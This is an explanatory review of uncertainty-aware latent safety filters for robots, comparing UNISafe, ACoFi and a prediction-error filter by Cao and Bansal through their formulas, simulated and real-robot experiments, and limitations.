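*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car whose world model was trained without examples of the car entering a dangerous region. In imagined rollouts where the car drove into that region, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. A critic trained on such rollouts wrongly learns that the region is safe.

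Their filter, UNISafe, treats a prediction that the model is unsure about as a failure in its own right. It replaces the failure classifier's margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where u is the ensemble disagreement about the latest transition, ε is a threshold and κ is a scaling factor. The new margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds ε. The critic and the recovery policy then train on this margin in imagination, so they learn to keep away from unfamiliar transitions as well as known failures.

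This use of disagreement partly avoids the problem that *Biased Dreams* describes. Because a reachability critic keeps the worst margin, a path with high disagreement on its first unfamiliar step counts as unsafe even if disagreement later falls. The method still depends on disagreement rising at least once.

Seo and colleagues set ε using conformal calibration on held-out trajectories from the world model's own dataset. Like other thresholds set on familiar data, this limits false alarms but not missed harms.

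#### Results for the car and the blocks

In one test, the car's world model learned only from 1,000 safe drives, which included no failures. UNISafe's critic missed 5% of the unsafe states and raised false alarms on 7% of the safe ones. Raising ε by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states it missed to 57%. A version that checked whether the predicted latent state was familiar, but not the transition that led to it, missed 44%. This fits the pattern in *Biased Dreams*, where wrong predictions end up among familiar states.

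The larger test used a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while the top one stayed on the bottom one. The world model learned from 3,000 trajectories, and each method ran from 1,000 starting positions:

| Method | Safe success | Failure | Not completed | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
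| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, with noise counted as uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary latent filter, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance over 1,000 trials. It also took control five times as often. The version in the last row, whose score doesn't separate a lack of data from randomness in the task, failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished.

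Seo and colleagues also built a filter for a real robot arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower. They replayed 50 recorded movements that had made the tower collapse, and fewer ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter. They caution that the ensemble is separate from the world model and may not reflect the model's true uncertainty, and that a prediction can be wrong even in situations similar to the training data.

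### ACoFi: adjusting the threshold during use

UNISafe's disagreement threshold is fixed before the robot starts work. The other two filters adjust while the robot is working, using adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021).

Suppose a system predicts something at every step and then observes how large its error was. It wants a bound q that the error exceeds on only a share α of the steps. At step t it sets q to the level that a share 1 − αₜ of past errors stayed below, and afterwards it updates

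αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which makes the next bound more cautious, and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss. Five misses in a row take αₜ from 0.2 to zero, at which point the bound becomes infinite and the system can't miss.

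This guarantees a bound for any sequence of errors, without the exchangeability that ordinary conformal calibration requires. With these settings and a starting value of α₁ = α, the share of misses over T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T. The bound is 1.7 percentage points over 1,000 steps but 17 points over 100, so the guarantee is weak for short tasks.

The guarantee is also easy to satisfy. A system could ignore its errors, use an infinite bound on four steps out of five and a bound of zero on the fifth, and still miss no more than 20% of the time. The guarantee limits how often misses occur but not when, so a robot's misses could all happen next to an obstacle.

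#### The critic's disagreement with itself

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply this rule to a reachability critic. Their filter, ACoFi, compares the critic's value for the last action with a target it can compute once the next image arrives:

score = max{ 0, Q(zₜ, aₜ) − target }.

The target is the discounted reachability value that also trains the critic. A positive score means that the critic's earlier estimate was too optimistic compared with its later one. Adaptive conformal inference turns the past scores into a bound q. The robot takes the task policy's next action only if that action's value is at least q + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ, which is close to q + ε when γ is close to 1. If ε is 0.1 and q rises from 0 to 0.3, the required value rises from about 0.1 to about 0.4.

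Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car with two obstacles and on the second Goal task for the Car robot in Safety-Gymnasium, using images in both. With the simulated car under its usual dynamics, unsafe steps fell from an average of 1.2 per run with a fixed threshold to zero. With random changes to its speed and steering, they fell from 3.4 to 2.4. The Safety-Gymnasium results, averaged over 25 runs of 1,000 steps, show a larger difference:

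| Method | Unsafe steps | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.2 | 36 | 1.2 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 20 | 0.8 |

At α = 0.2, ACoFi reduced unsafe steps by three quarters and reached at least as many goals as the fixed threshold, though both filters kept the car from completing most of the task. The learned critic's ratings, not actual collisions, determine which steps count as unsafe, so a collision that the critic wrongly rated as safe would count as a success.

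The guarantee has the same limitation, since it applies to the critic's values rather than real harm. Huriot and colleagues call it a soft guarantee and say that the recovery policy is not guaranteed to be safe either. They reason that changes in the critic's values during use should at least correlate with changes in real safety.

### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal object that neither disagreement nor the critic's self-consistency checks anything against reality. Their filter makes this check at each step. The world model predicts the next latent state ẑ, the robot acts, and the encoder infers a latent state z from the new image. The distance between z and ẑ is the prediction error.

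Adaptive conformal inference turns the recent errors into a radius r. Before the next action, the filter searches all latent states within distance r of the new prediction and uses the lowest critic value it finds:

V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ r.

The robot carries out the task policy's action if V̄ is above a threshold δ. Otherwise, the recovery policy takes over. Suppose the critic's value at the predicted state is 0.5 and falls by 0.3 per unit of distance in the worst direction. With δ = 0.15, the filter accepts the action at a radius of 1, where V̄ is 0.2, and rejects it at a radius of 1.5, where V̄ is 0.05.

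Cao and Bansal cap the radius because a very large one would include latent states that correspond to nothing real. They set the cap from errors on held-out trajectories. The filter starts with the radius at this cap and becomes less cautious as evidence grows that the model is accurate.

#### The slippery car

Cao and Bansal first tested the filters on the simulated car in the slippery zone, where it hit the obstacle with both ACoFi and UNISafe. ACoFi's score stayed at zero because the critic and its target shared the same error. UNISafe's ensemble had learned only from drives on normal ground, and all of its members made similar wrong predictions, so they disagreed no more inside the zone than outside.

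The distance between predicted and observed latent states rose as soon as the car entered the zone. The radius grew, V̄ fell, and the recovery policy steered the car away in time. With one drive per filter, this case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often each filter fails.

#### A simulated arm and a vase

The second test measured failures in a task where a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted trajectories, of which 1,286 were failures. When no disturbance was deliberately added, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and completed the task about as often as the others.

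They then created a mismatch between the model and the robot, either by changing the duration of each predicted step or by giving the model images two or four steps old. Under these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the ordinary latent filter. UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the arm often stalled because ensemble disagreement kept crossing the threshold. UNISafe treated each crossing as a failure, and the recovery policy couldn't return the arm to states where disagreement was low.

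Cao and Bansal's filter has no rule against unfamiliar states, so it can return control to the task policy once its predictions match the images again. Even so, more attempts went unfinished than before the changes, because the policy had never learned to continue after an interruption. They point out that the arm can try again after stalling but cannot undo toppling a vase.

#### 480 runs with a tomato

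A real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal trained the world model on 350 successful and 150 failed attempts. They then replayed 40 recorded movements, 20 that had succeeded and 20 that had failed, under each of three conditions. They ran these 120 replays with each of four filters, and the resulting 480 runs show how many failures each filter prevents and how many successes it spoils.

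In familiar conditions, all four filters rescued many of the failed movements. When the recording jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter prevented many failures, while ACoFi and the ordinary filter prevented few. When the model received images ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the new filter still rescued many movements, twice as many as the best of the others. UNISafe's disagreement barely changed, possibly because old images look normal.

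Replays favour UNISafe in one respect, because the arm follows a fixed recording and can't get stuck as it did in simulation. With 20 replays in each group, a difference of one or two rescues means little, but the differences with delayed images were larger.

#### What the method can't promise

The filter responds only after a prediction has gone wrong. If the first bad prediction leads to harm, for example when a cup suddenly slips from the gripper, the filter has no earlier error to learn from. Starting with the largest radius helps at the beginning of a run, but the filter may have reduced it by the middle.

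The coverage theorem concerns only the size of latent errors, and its guarantee is weak. With the settings from the tomato experiment, it guarantees that in at least 75% of runs, the error exceeds the radius on at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/T of the T steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, that is about 56% of the steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter can break this assumption by taking recovery actions absent from the calibration data.

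Even when the real next state lies within the radius, the critic's estimate for it may be wrong. The critic learned from the same world model, so on slippery ground its estimates are still based on the car moving at its normal speed on every later step. The search for the lowest value compensates for this only indirectly, by making the filter intervene earlier. Because the error is a distance between latent states, it can't reveal a hazard that the encoder leaves out.
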